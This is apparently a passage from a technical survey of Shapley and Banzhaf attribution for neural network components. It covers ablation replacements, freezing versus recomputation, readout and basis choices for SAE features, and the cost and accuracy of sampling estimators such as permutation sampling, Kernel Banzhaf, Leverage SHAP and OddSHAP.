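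Some researchers ablate connections instead of components. Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating one of its outgoing connections changes what only one of them receives. In the GPT-2 test, Miller and colleagues got much higher percentages when they ablated the connections outside the circuit than when they ablated the components outside it.

Some value functions work only for certain sets of players. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes between layers and takes the total flow through the network as the value. The flow out of each player is then its Shapley value, as long as all the players are in the same layer. If the players come from several layers, these scores no longer add up to the total, because the same flow is counted in more than one layer.

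### What "off" means

Suppose a component's activation is 5 on the current input and averages 4.8 over a dataset, and each unit of activation adds one point to the readout whatever the other components do. The component scores 5 if turning it off means replacing its activation with zero, 0.2 if the replacement is the dataset average, and 2 if the replacement is its activation of 3 on some other input. These scores differ only because the replacements differ. For each replacement, the component's marginal contribution is the same in every coalition, so the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the leave-one-out effect are equal.

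Zero is the simplest replacement but the hardest to justify, because a zero activation is not inherently neutral. Later components in a transformer are trained with the usual total in the residual stream, so zeroing the output of even a component that is irrelevant to the task can disrupt relevant ones. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) says researchers consider zero ablation aggressive for this reason, and reports that zero ablation required keeping more components to maintain good performance. For a similar reason, Ghorbani and Zou chose the mean, which preserves the average signal passing out of the layer.

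Resampling replaces the activation with one from another input. Like replacing it with the mean, this removes only information that varies across the dataset and leaves whatever is constant. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this in a tiny transformer whose weights come from a hand-written program instead of training. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries a signal to an attention head, which uses only the position of each character from that signal. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling the connection changes nothing and it is a null player. Zeroing it removes the positions, and the program fails. An earlier evaluation had penalized three circuit-finding algorithms for omitting connections of this kind, because its answer key was based on zeroing while the algorithms used resampling or approximations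 to it. Once the algorithms and the answer key both used resampling, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

The task therefore depends on the replacement. For the GPT-2 circuit, Miller and colleagues recommend zeros to study both how the model predicts that a name should come next and how it picks the right one, and mean values to study only how it picks the right name. The dataset used to compute the mean also matters, since the circuit's score rose steadily as they averaged over more prompts.

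*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which replacing a component's value can damage the output. The first, deletion, is the loss of the information that the component carried about the input, and only this part of the damage measures what the component contributed. In the second, called spoofing, the new value may carry false information, so that the network responds as it would to a different input. It may also contradict the remaining components, so that later activations take on values that never occurred in training.

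To reduce spoofing, they learn the replacement, starting from the mean and using gradient descent to find the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the original ones. A constant carries no information about the input, so deletion is still complete, and any further damage from zeros, means or resampled values must be spoofing. For the median component on the same task in GPT-2, the learned constant did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zeros, 33.0 per cent as much as means and 17.7 per cent as much as resampled values. If these figures are typical, most of the damage measured by the older methods is spoofing.

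Li and Janson also compared the methods against a form of resampling that takes the replacement activation from the same sentence with different names. Learned constants gave the component ranking closest to the one from this resampling, with a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.590 for zeros. Paired sentences give consistent replacements, but someone has to design the pairs for each new task, and some tasks have no good pairs.

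A learned constant for one head is chosen to work best when every other component is on. With half of the others off, a different constant might do better, but refitting the constants for every coalition would take far too much computation in all but the smallest games. The learned constant is also guaranteed to do the least damage only when the head is removed from the intact network. Any other marginal contribution is a difference between two damaged networks, and the constant can make it larger or smaller.

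### Networks with half their components missing

Training adjusts each component of a network to work with all the others present. Ablating one component is a small disturbance, but ablating half of them at once gives the rest a mixture of signals they never received in training, even if each replacement value is plausible on its own. With resampling, the replacements may come from many different inputs and be inconsistent with each other and with the components still on. When a coalition leaves out this many components, v(S) measures the behavior of a badly damaged network.

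Ghorbani and Zou switched off filters in Inception-v3 one by one in random order. Once performance fell below a threshold, they counted the marginal contributions of all remaining filters as zero.

The damage affects leave-one-out least, because leave-one-out uses only the intact network and networks that lack one component. It affects the Banzhaf value most, because in a large game that value depends almost entirely on coalitions of about half the components. If the network no longer works at that size, practically every Banzhaf value is zero.

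The Shapley value gives equal weight to every number of active components, so it always includes some nearly intact networks. Suppose a network stops working once more than a tenth of its components are off. In about nine-tenths of the orders in which the components can be switched on, a given component is added to a network that isn't working and contributes nothing, so its score comes from the remaining tenth. The scores still add up to the intact network's performance, but they reflect only the components' effects in networks that are at least nine-tenths complete. That may be what a researcher wants, but it isn't apparent from the formula.

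This assumes that the measured value stays steady once the network is broken. That is fair for accuracy, since a broken classifier does about as well as guessing. But the margin between two answers can keep rising and falling long after the output has stopped making sense. In any one ordering of the components, these swings cancel out in the total but remain in the scores of the components that cause them.

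One remedy is to limit the game to a few features. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) uses only the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and one word position as players and leaves the rest of the activation alone, so even the empty coalition removes only part of one activation. The paper also tests gentler versions that keep each feature with probability 0.75 instead of 0.5, or subtract only half of each removed feature's contribution.

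Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception to this problem. Each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each word. *SHAPE* (2026), which scores experts in order to prune them, points out that such a model already works by forming coalitions. Running with most experts off is therefore normal. But the router selects a fixed number of experts to suit the input, so a random set may still be unlike anything the model has run with, and the grand coalition, with all experts on, never occurs.

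### What "on" means

The experimenter has to define what it means for a component to be on, because its inputs may come from components that are off. The component can recompute its activation from those altered inputs, as it would in a normal run of the network with those components off. Or the experimenter can freeze it at the activation it had in the intact network.

In a two-component chain, component a feeds component b, and b feeds the output. The input is 1, each component copies what it receives, and a component that is off outputs 0. With recomputation, the output is 1 only if both are on, because b receives 0 when a is off, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If b is frozen, it outputs 1 whenever it is on, even if a is off, so a gets 0 and b gets 1.

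A third experiment runs the network on a corrupted input, here 0, and restores the components in the coalition to their original activations. The other components recompute their activations from their inputs instead of being held at zero. If only a is restored, b copies it and the output is 1. Restoring only b also gives an output of 1.

| Experiment | v({a}) | v({b}) | v({a, b}) | Shapley values of a, b | Leave-one-out effects of a, b |
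|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate, recompute | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |
| Ablate, freeze | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Restore in a corrupted run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |

With only two components, the Banzhaf values equal the Shapley values, and neither index distinguishes the game in which both components are necessary from the one in which either is enough. Miller and colleagues note that the games differ because, when researchers restore activations in a corrupted run, the original signal can travel through parts of the network outside the set they are testing.

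With recomputation, each component in a chain of k has a Shapley value of 1/k and a Banzhaf value of 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. Counting more of the intermediate steps as components therefore lowers every score in the chain, even though the network is the same.

The same difficulty arises with input features. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) discusses a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery. Its inputs are the season, whether it is raining, whether a sprinkler is on and whether the pavement is wet, but it computes its prediction from only the last two. Methods that switch each input independently, which resembles freezing, give the season a score of zero, even though the season influences the rain and the sprinkler. Asymmetric Shapley values, a variant, give the season all the credit. Causal Shapley values, another variant, divide the credit between the season and the variables it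 influences, so an input can lose credit merely because someone added its effects to the list of inputs.

Wang and colleagues avoid the choice by scoring the connections. For any cut that separates the sources from the output, they require the scores of the connections it crosses to add up to the full change in output. In the chain, every cut crosses one connection, so each connection gets the full 1. Scores along a path therefore don't add up to the total, and summing them counts the same effect several times.

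Freezing isolates what a component passes directly to the output, and it can also make the calculation much easier. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes a method that freezes enough of a transformer layer to make the layer's output a linear function of the attention paid to each word. In a linear game, a component makes the same marginal contribution to every coalition, so all three scores are equal. Freezing removed the interactions here, so the result is not evidence that the running model lacks them. Anyone who plans to disable components in a model needs the recomputed game, because disabling them changes what the rest of the model computes.

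The choice does not arise when no component is downstream of another, as with SAE features at a single layer and position, which all come from the same activation.

### The readout and the inputs

A language model's last step is to give every possible next word a raw score, called a logit. A common readout is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Suppose the model chooses between two answers, this difference is −1 when components a and b are both off, and turning on each component adds 2.

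| Components on | Logit difference | Probability of the right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| a or b | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| a and b | 3 | 0.95 | 1 |
| *Leave-one-out effect of each* | 2 | 0.22 | 0 |
| *Shapley value of each* | 2 | 0.34 | 1/2 |

The two components don't interact when the readout is logit difference, but they are perfect substitutes when it is accuracy. If the logit difference had started at −3, the model would have needed both components to answer correctly, so measuring accuracy would have made them appear to work only together. Apparent redundancy or cooperation may therefore be due to the readout.

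*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports several readouts, including the probability of the correct word, whether that word is among the model's top one, five or ten choices, and the KL divergence, which measures how far the whole distribution over next words has moved from the original. The same component can have a positive contribution under one readout and a negative one under another. For example, switching on a component that pushes the model towards a wrong answer lowers the logit difference. But that component is on in the intact model, so switching it on can also bring the output closer to the original distribution, which counts as a positive contribution when the readout measures closeness.

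Some readouts are further from the model's behaviour. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compute SHAP scores for a small classifier trained on SAE features of GPT-2, rather than for GPT-2 itself. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses attention patterns instead of an output. It records which position each attention head attends to most, and defines the value of a set of heads as the joint entropy of these records, a measure of how varied they are. It then prunes the heads with the lowest approximate Shapley values. A head that attends to many different positions can score highly even if nothing later in the network uses its output.

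Scores also depend on the inputs. When the readout is a plain average over a dataset, a component that adds one point on half of the prompts and subtracts one on the rest gets a score of zero by linearity, the same as a component that does nothing. The variation between prompts can be large. Miller and colleagues found that the GPT-2 circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and did better when the answer was the second name in the sentence than when it was the first.

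Percentages need extra care because linearity fails for them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) subtracts the fully ablated network's readout from both the circuit's average readout and the full model's, then divides the first result by the second. Dividing prompt by prompt and then averaging can give a very different figure. Suppose that, after this subtraction, the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 10 and 0.1, and a circuit's are 5 and 1. The averages are 5.05 for the full model and 3 for the circuit, so the circuit recovers 59 per cent. Calculated separately, the percentages are 50 and 1,000, which average 525. In the GPT-2 test, the percentages for individual prompts reached tens of thousands.

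### Directions depend on the basis

Attributing an output to directions also requires choosing how to split the activation into a sum, because many splits are possible. For example, suppose the activation is (h₁, h₂) = (1, 1) and the output is ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the components lie along the two coordinate axes, and turning one off sets its coordinate to zero, then the output is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2.

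If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one direction points along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). The activation lies entirely along (1, 1), so switching that direction on produces the whole output and switching on the other does nothing. The scores are therefore 1 and 0. The network, input, readout and index are unchanged, but the number of components that matter has gone from two to one.

A direction's score therefore depends on the whole set of directions in the game. Neurons are arguably a natural set, because the network applies its nonlinear function to each of them separately, but the residual stream has no such preferred axes. SAE features are a learned candidate for a good set, and Ma and colleagues offer some support for using them. In all 18 settings they tested, the effects of SAE features were closer to additive than those of rotated versions.

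Removing a feature is also ambiguous when directions overlap. Suppose x = u₁ + u₂ for unit vectors with u₁·u₂ = 0.6. The first feature contributes 1 × u₁, but x·u₁ is 1.6, so projecting u₁ out of x also removes part of the second feature's contribution. When both directions are projected out in turn, the result depends on the order. SAE directions almost always overlap, since there are usually more of them than dimensions, so subtracting each feature's own contribution aⱼuⱼ is safer.

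### Where the reconstruction error goes

An SAE reconstructs an activation only approximately, so the game's definition has to account for the reconstruction error. Ma and colleagues start from the original activation and subtract the contributions of the features absent from the coalition. Every coalition therefore retains this error and all features outside the game, and the grand coalition is exactly the original activation.

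The alternative is to rebuild the activation from only the features that are on. This drops the reconstruction error from every coalition, so the grand coalition gives the model's output on the reconstruction, not on the original activation. The Shapley values add up to the difference between that output and the empty coalition's output, so they can miss behaviour that depends on the error. If the game covers only some of the features, the others are also dropped from every coalition.

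Leaving out the error can reduce every feature's score to 0. Suppose the activation is a single number, 3, which is the sum of 1 from each of two features and an error of 1, and the output is ReLU(activation − 2). With subtraction, the activation is 3 when both features are on, 2 when one is on and 1 when neither is. The output is 1 only when both are on, so each feature has a Shapley value of 1/2. Rebuilding leaves out the error, so the activation never exceeds 2, the output is always 0 and both features have a Shapley value of 0.

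Xie and Al-Moubayed set a feature to zero, rebuild the activation and compare the result with an unedited reconstruction, so that they don't mistake reconstruction error for an effect of the edit. The comparison removes any constant shift that the error causes, but it doesn't help in the example, because the unedited reconstruction has already lost the output that the edit would have changed. Subtracting the feature's contribution from the original activation is the better default when the question is about the original model.

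### ConceptSHAP

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, defined an early game over directions with a value function unlike any of these. They learned a set of unit vectors in an intermediate layer, which they called concepts, and measured how much of the network's accuracy remained when the later layers received only information about those concepts.

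For each part of an input, such as a patch of an image, they measure how strongly the activation points along each concept and set weak matches to zero. A second, small network g then turns these concept scores back into an activation, and the original later layers make a prediction from it. The completeness of a set of concepts is

η = (best accuracy from the concept scores − accuracy of random guessing) / (accuracy of the original model − accuracy of random guessing)

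where "best" means with the best possible g. In practice they train a g with 500 hidden units. A set that supports the model's full accuracy has completeness 1, and a useless set has 0. ConceptSHAP is the Shapley value of each concept in the game with v(S) = η(S).

One example of completeness uses m independent fair coin flips as concepts and a model that outputs whether the number of heads is odd. Knowing all but one of the flips gives no information about the output, so every incomplete set of concepts has completeness 0 and the full set has completeness 1. Only the full set has a nonzero dividend, and the Shapley value splits it equally, so each concept gets 1/m.

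Because the definition allows a new g for each set, the value measures how much useful information the concepts in S contain, whether or not the original network uses it in that form. If two concepts carry the same information, g can recover one from the other, so removing either one barely lowers the coalition's value. Off-distribution activations are also less of a problem, because g is trained to produce activations that the later layers can use. However, the score is then a less direct measure of the effect of removing a direction from the running network. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) adds that ConceptSHAP explains a model at the class level and underestimates the local structure of individual inputs.

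### What a published score must state

Miller and colleagues specify a circuit test by six choices: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components or connections, the replacement value, the word positions, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to do so inside or outside the circuit. A Shapley or Banzhaf score needs a longer description:

- the full list of components, and which parts of the network stay on in every coalition
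- the replacement for a component that is off, the data it came from, and the word positions at which it applies
- whether components that are on recompute their activations or keep their original ones, and whether the run starts from the original input or a corrupted one
- the readout and any normalisation, with the values of v(N) and v(∅), so that a reader can check what Shapley values should add up to
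- the prompts, whether averaging came before or after any division, and how much the scores vary from prompt to prompt
- for directions, the complete set and the method of removal; for SAE features, also which autoencoder supplied them and what happened to the reconstruction error
- the index, with the inclusion probability if it is a weighted Banzhaf value, and whether the scores are raw or normalised

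## Exact computation and sampling estimates

Once the game is fixed, measuring v(S) for one prompt takes one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output. A game with n components has 2ⁿ coalitions, so each extra component doubles the number of passes needed to measure them all.

### The cost of exact scores

Sixteen components form 65,536 coalitions, and measuring them all takes about a minute per prompt at an assumed 1,000 passes per second. With 22 components there are about 4.2 million coalitions, which take 70 minutes. With 116 there are about 8 × 10³⁴, which would take more than 10²⁴ years at the same speed.

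The Shapley values, Banzhaf values, leave-one-out effects and dividends can all be computed from the full table of coalition values. For a game of 16 SAE features, researchers therefore don't have to choose an index before running the experiment.

Without assumptions about v, an algorithm must measure every coalition to compute exact scores. Under both indices, each coalition's value enters every component's score with a nonzero weight, so changing v(S) for one unmeasured coalition would change all the scores.

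Reading the network's weights doesn't help in general either. Suppose a network outputs 1 when component i is on and the on-off pattern of the other components satisfies some logical formula, and 0 otherwise. The marginal contribution of i is 1 for each pattern that satisfies the formula and 0 for the rest, so its Shapley and Banzhaf values are above zero exactly when the formula has a solution. Deciding whether a formula has a solution is NP-hard, and nobody knows an algorithm that does it quickly for every formula. The Banzhaf value multiplied by 2ⁿ⁻¹ is the number of solutions, which is at least as hard to find.

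The same example rules out a fast method that always gets within, say, 10 per cent of the true score, because it would have to return zero exactly when the true score is zero. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, note that estimating Shapley values with multiplicative error is NP-hard. Estimating the score to within a fixed margin, such as ±0.05, is much easier, and random sampling can do it.

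### Models with fast exact algorithms

Some models have enough structure to avoid the enumeration. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) lists exact Shapley algorithms for linear models, decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods, graph neural networks and Gaussian processes. Decision trees also have a fast exact algorithm for Banzhaf values.

Product games show how structure helps. Suppose v(S) is the product of a number uⱼ for each component j in S, with v(∅) = 1. If each component is on with probability p, the multilinear extension is also a product, with a factor 1 − p + puⱼ for each component. The slope for component i is

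(uᵢ − 1) · (product of 1 − p + puⱼ over all j other than i)

As before, the slope at p = 1/2 is the Banzhaf value and its average over p is the Shapley value. The slope is a polynomial in p of degree n − 1, so a standard numerical method can compute its average exactly from about n/2 values of p. For 116 components, this means evaluating the slope at 58 values of p instead of evaluating 8 × 10³⁴ coalitions. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) points out that the leaves of decision trees produce games of this kind. An input reaches a leaf only if it meets every condition on the path, so the leaf's contribution is a product. Both values are linear in the game, so the scores for a tree are the sums of the scores for its leaves.

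A transformer with ablated components has no such structure unless the experimenter freezes enough of it to make the game linear. Trees are useful here mainly for testing sampling estimates, because they provide exact scores for games with 100 players or more. Most of the measured errors below therefore come from games whose players are a tree model's input features. The rest come mostly from small games over image patches or words. None of these benchmarks uses neurons or attention heads as players.

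### Permutation sampling

The Shapley value is the average change in v when a component comes on, taken over all orders. A random sample of orders therefore gives an estimate:

1. Shuffle the n components.
2. Start with all of them off and switch them on one at a time in the shuffled order, measuring v after each step.
3. For each component, record the change in v at its step.
4. Repeat with new orders, and average each component's recorded changes.

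Evaluating one ordering of the components takes about n forward passes and gives one marginal contribution per component. These contributions always sum to v(N) − v(∅), so the estimates have the correct total even after a single ordering. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the individual scores are accurate.

The estimate has no systematic error, and its random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders sampled. If a component's marginal contributions have standard deviation σ, then m orders give a 95 per cent margin of about 1.96σ/√m. With σ = 0.5 and a target margin of 0.05, m must be at least (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.05)², which rounds up to 385 orders. With 116 components, this takes about 45,000 forward passes per prompt. Halving the margin would take four times as many passes.

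In a game whose output is 0 or 1, if switching a component on never lowers the output, each marginal contribution is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is at most 0.5. If some contributions can be −1, the standard deviation can reach 1.

The margin also applies to each component separately, so among 116 components, about six will have estimates that are off by more than 0.05. To be 95 per cent sure that all 116 estimates are within 0.05, the multiplier has to rise from 1.96 to about 3.5, which takes roughly 1,240 orders.

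A margin of 0.05 may also be too coarse. If the readout rises from 0 to 1 as 116 components are switched on, the average Shapley value is only 0.0086. If the readout is also always 0 or 1, and switching on a component never lowers it, estimating a score of that size to within a tenth of its value takes about 44,000 orders, or 5 million passes. Larger scores can be found with fewer passes.

Averaging over a dataset need not multiply the number of passes. Because Shapley values are linear, the experimenter can draw a new prompt for each order, and 385 orders are still enough if the standard deviation, which now includes differences between prompts, remains 0.5. Computing separate scores for each of 1,000 prompts would take 45 million passes.

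### Truncation and adaptive sampling

In a game with all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 as players, evaluating one ordering of the filters takes 17,216 passes. Ghorbani and Zou combined permutation sampling with two shortcuts to make the computation feasible.

The first is truncation. As they remove filters from the intact network, they count all further changes as zero once accuracy falls below a threshold. Removing about 10 per cent of the filters at random breaks Inception-v3, and removing about 20 per cent breaks SqueezeNet, a smaller network that they trained to classify gender from photographs of faces. Truncation therefore skips most of the passes in each order, which makes the calculation nearly ten times faster.

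The second shortcut comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines without playing the bad ones too often. Ghorbani and Zou wanted to identify the top 100 filters and did not need exact scores for the rest. They kept a running average and a confidence interval for each filter. In each round, they sampled only the filters whose interval contained the current 100th-largest estimate, since the others were already clearly inside or outside the top 100. Sampling ended when no interval contained that estimate, up to a tolerance of 0.0001.

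On SqueezeNet, which has 2,976 filters, plain permutation sampling needed on the order of 100,000 samples per filter. The adaptive method needed 8.7 per cent as many on average. It used fewer than 10,000 for most filters, but a small group near the boundary still needed many samples. The two methods' scores had a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 would mean that they ranked the filters in the same order.

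The tenfold reduction depends partly on a cautious stopping rule. At the 95 per cent level, the confidence interval formula includes a term of about 8.6/(t − 1) after t samples, even if all the samples are identical. This term takes about 86,000 samples to fall to 0.0001. Much of the plain method's sampling is therefore due to this term rather than to variation in the filters. Ghorbani and Zou call the bounds pessimistic.

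The full calculation for Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Ghorbani and Zou report 3,000 rounds, most of them truncated after fewer than 1,500 filters, and about 4.5 × 10⁷ passes in total. But 3,000 times 1,500 is 4.5 × 10⁶, so one of these figures is probably off by a factor of ten.

### The bias from truncation

More sampling reduces random error but not the bias from truncation. In the earlier game where a, b and c together add 12 points and d always adds 3.5, the Shapley values are 4, 4, 4 and 3.5. Suppose the experimenter removes components in random order and stops each pass when the readout falls below 5. Removing any of a, b or c takes it below 5, so d gets credit only if it is removed first, which happens in a quarter of the orders. Its score falls from 3.5 to about 0.9, while the other three stay at 4.

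The components that lose the most attribution are those that keep working after the main mechanism has failed. A researcher who cares only about the nearly intact network might accept this, but the result is no longer the Shapley value.

In Inception-v3, the recorded changes in each order add up to the network's accuracy minus its accuracy at the stopping point. With a threshold of 20 per cent, truncation therefore leaves out at most 20 percentage points, or about 0.001 points per filter on average, which is below the tolerance of 0.01 points. This omission would affect the ranking only if it fell mostly on a few filters. Ghorbani and Zou report how much time truncation saves, but not how much it changes the scores.

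Truncation is riskier when the readout is a logit difference, which can keep changing after the network has broken.

### Reusing every coalition for Banzhaf values

The simplest way to estimate the Banzhaf value of component i is to turn each of the other components on or off by coin toss, then measure v with i off and with i on. Each pair of passes gives one marginal contribution for i alone. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and a margin of error of 0.05, each component needs 385 pairs, so 116 components need 385 × 2 × 116 passes, or about 89,000.

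Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, a paper on scoring training examples, describe a much cheaper method called maximum sample reuse. They toss a coin for every component, including i, and measure v once for the resulting coalition. After many such measurements, the estimate for component i is

(average of v over coalitions with i) − (average of v over coalitions without i)

The Banzhaf index of component i can be estimated by sampling coalitions, with an independent fair coin flip deciding whether each component is included, and subtracting the average output of coalitions without i from the average output of those with i. Because the flips are independent, every combination of the other components is equally likely whether or not i is included. The expected difference between the two averages is therefore the average marginal contribution of i, which is its Banzhaf index. Each coalition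 either contains a component or lacks it, so a single measurement updates the estimates for all n components.

In the game with one essential component a and two substitutes b and c, the output appears in two of the four coalitions that include b and in one of the four without it. The Banzhaf value of b is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, as before.

Wang and Jia prove error bounds for readouts between 0 and 1. To bring the estimates for all n components within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, the simple method needs on the order of (n/ε²) log(n/δ) measurements. Sample reuse needs on the order of (1/ε²) log(n/δ), and every method needs at least on the order of 1/ε. Because n appears only inside the logarithm in the bound for sample reuse, going from 116 components to 17,216 with δ = 0.05 raises that bound by only about two thirds.

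If the readout has a standard deviation of 0.5, sample reuse takes about 1,540 passes to estimate the values of all 116 components with a 95 per cent margin of error of 0.05. The simple method takes 89,000 passes, and permutation sampling for Shapley values takes 45,000.

Wang and Jia's claim that only the Banzhaf value has an estimator of this kind is too strong. The argument requires only that each component be included independently, so it also works for the weighted Banzhaf value with any inclusion probability strictly between 0 and 1. With a probability of 0.9, only a tenth of the measurements have a given component off, so the same precision takes about 2.8 times as many passes as with 0.5 if the readout varies equally in both groups. This still takes little compute, and the network stays much closer to its intact state.

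The Shapley value doesn't allow this, because coalition sizes would have to follow one distribution when i is on and a different one when i is off, for every i at once. Reweighting the measurements can correct the mismatch but makes the estimates very noisy.

### When sample reuse is worse

The error of a sample-reuse estimate depends on the variation in v itself, which can be much larger than the variation in marginal contributions. In an additive game, a component's marginal contribution never varies, so the simple method finds its score from a single pair of passes, while sample reuse still has to average out the effects of all the other components. With 116 components, sample reuse needs fewer passes than the simple method only if the standard deviation of the marginal contributions is more than about 13 per cent of the standard deviation of v.

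Liu and colleagues compared the simple method with sample reuse on eight datasets, allowing 20 measurements per player. They measured the relative squared error, which is the sum of the squared errors in the scores divided by the sum of the squared true scores. On a crime dataset with 101 input features, the median error was 0.012 for the simple method and 0.055 for sample reuse. Results were similar on the other seven datasets.

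The poor result for sample reuse probably has more to do with these games than with the method. In an additive game with many players, sample reuse has an expected error of just under 0.05 at 20 measurements per player. Its median errors on the eight datasets ranged from 0.037 to 0.055, so the games were probably close to additive, where the simple method does best. A game over attention heads could favour sample reuse if many of the heads can substitute for one another.

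### Regression estimators

Both indices are the coefficients of a least-squares fit over all coalitions, so one can estimate them by running the same fit on a random sample of coalitions. This regression can reuse each sampled coalition for every component without treating the effects of the other components as noise.

Kernel Banzhaf, proposed by Liu and colleagues, samples coalitions by including each component with probability 1/2, then fits all the coefficients at once. For each sampled coalition, it also measures the complement, which contains exactly the components the coalition leaves out. On the crime dataset, its median error was 0.0008, about a fifteenth of the simple method's error with the same number of measurements. The fit accounts for each component's separate effect, so only interactions between components contribute to the error.

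Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP does the same for Shapley values. It draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel and requires the fitted coefficients to sum to v(N) − v(∅). The version in the SHAP software also uses complements and avoids measuring a coalition twice.

Musco and Witter argue that KernelSHAP draws too many coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. With 116 components, about 19 per cent of its draws have exactly one component on or one off. Their method, Leverage SHAP, picks a size uniformly from 1 to n − 1 and then a random coalition of that size, which reduces the share of these draws to 1.7 per cent. The regression then reweights the measurements to keep the target the same. The method is named after leverage scores, which measure how strongly a least-squares fit depends on each data point. The leverage score of a coalition of size s is 1 divided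 by the number of coalitions of that size.

They tested the methods with 10 measurements per player, again using trees with known Shapley values. For a crime dataset with 101 features, this meant about 1,010 measurements:

| Method | Median relative squared error |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, basic version | 0.088 |
| KernelSHAP in the SHAP software | 0.016 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.009 |

Most of the improvement over the basic version comes from measuring complements, which alone cut Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of about four or more.

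Leverage SHAP and Kernel Banzhaf have similar guarantees. With on the order of n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ) measurements, the relative squared error is at most εγ with probability at least 1 − δ. Here γ measures how badly the best additive formula fits the game, relative to the size of the fitted part. It is zero if the game is exactly additive and grows with the interactions. The guarantee is therefore weakest for networks with many substitutes or groups that work only together. These cases are the main reason for using Shapley values and Banzhaf indices instead of leave-one-out.

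### Why complements help

Measuring each coalition together with its complement is so effective because of how the two indices weight coalitions. In the score of component i, the values of a coalition S and its complement N∖S have weights of equal size and opposite sign, so each score depends only on the differences v(S) − v(N∖S). Anything that affects both values equally cancels as soon as the pair is measured, instead of averaging out over many samples.

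Fumagalli and colleagues split the value function v into an odd part, [v(S) − v(N∖S)]/2, and an even part, [v(S) + v(N∖S)]/2, and prove that the Shapley value depends only on the odd part. If a game has no interactions among three or more players, KernelSHAP that samples each coalition together with its complement recovers the exact Shapley values once it has enough samples to solve the regression.

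### Estimators from 2026

Fumagalli and colleagues use this result in a method called OddSHAP. It measures pairs of complementary coalitions, fits decision trees to the results to find which larger interactions matter, and adds only the odd-sized ones to the regression.

They compared it with ten other estimators at about 100 measurements per player. The table gives the mean squared errors for a language model that classifies film reviews, an image transformer and a tree model. Errors are comparable only within a column, because the readouts have different scales.

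| Method | Language model, 14 players | Image model, 16 players | Tree model, 101 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00062 | 0.00012 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000077 | 0.000035 | 0.75 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.000031 | 0.000010 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.000013 | 0.13 |
| FFD-RD | 0.0016 | 0.00053 | not run |

RegressionMSR fits trees to the measured values, computes the exact Shapley values of the trees, and then corrects for the trees' errors. It was slightly better than OddSHAP on the two neural networks, though OddSHAP had the best average rank over all eight games.

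FFD-RD measures a fixed set of coalitions and assumes no interactions among five or more players. It did very well on most of the tree models. On the two neural networks, it did worse than permutation sampling and had more than 30 times the error of OddSHAP. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that interactions among this many players are mostly negligible in trees but remain strong in deep networks. An estimator's accuracy on trees is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on a network's components.

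All these methods decide how to choose coalitions before seeing any results. *ShaplEIG* (2026) introduced a method that chooses each coalition based on earlier measurements. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of every unmeasured coalition and how uncertain each prediction is. The model treats two coalitions as similar if they include and exclude mostly the same players. The method then measures the coalition predicted to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. The original experiments stopped at 512 measurements, and a run with 2,048 could take up to 23 hours, nearly all of it spent choosing coalitions.

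ShapleyOG, the faster version by Rundel and colleagues, models only the odd part of the game and updates its settings less often. These changes made it 233 to 1,634 times faster, with about the same accuracy. In 15 games with 13 to 111 players, they compared it with six non-adaptive estimators at equal budgets of 256 to 8,192 measurements. Its average rank was between 1.3 and 1.5, against 2.0 to 2.6 for OddSHAP, and it sometimes needed about half as many measurements for the same accuracy. The advantage was less consistent in small games. With a language model and 14 players, its average rank was 2.9 at the smallest budget and 1.7 at the largest.

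The time spent choosing coalitions still affects how soon a method reaches a given accuracy. OddSHAP is faster if a measurement takes 0.01 seconds, while ShapleyOG is faster at 0.1 seconds or more. A small language model can process many coalitions in one batch, so each takes very little time, but ShapleyOG picks only two at a time. ShapleyOG is therefore better suited to a large model and a few prompts.

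### Noisy measurements

Estimates can have error because v(S) itself is noisy, as well as from measuring too few coalitions. Wang and Jia studied this noise for training examples, where v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on the examples in S. Training involves random choices, so repeating it with the same S gives a different accuracy.

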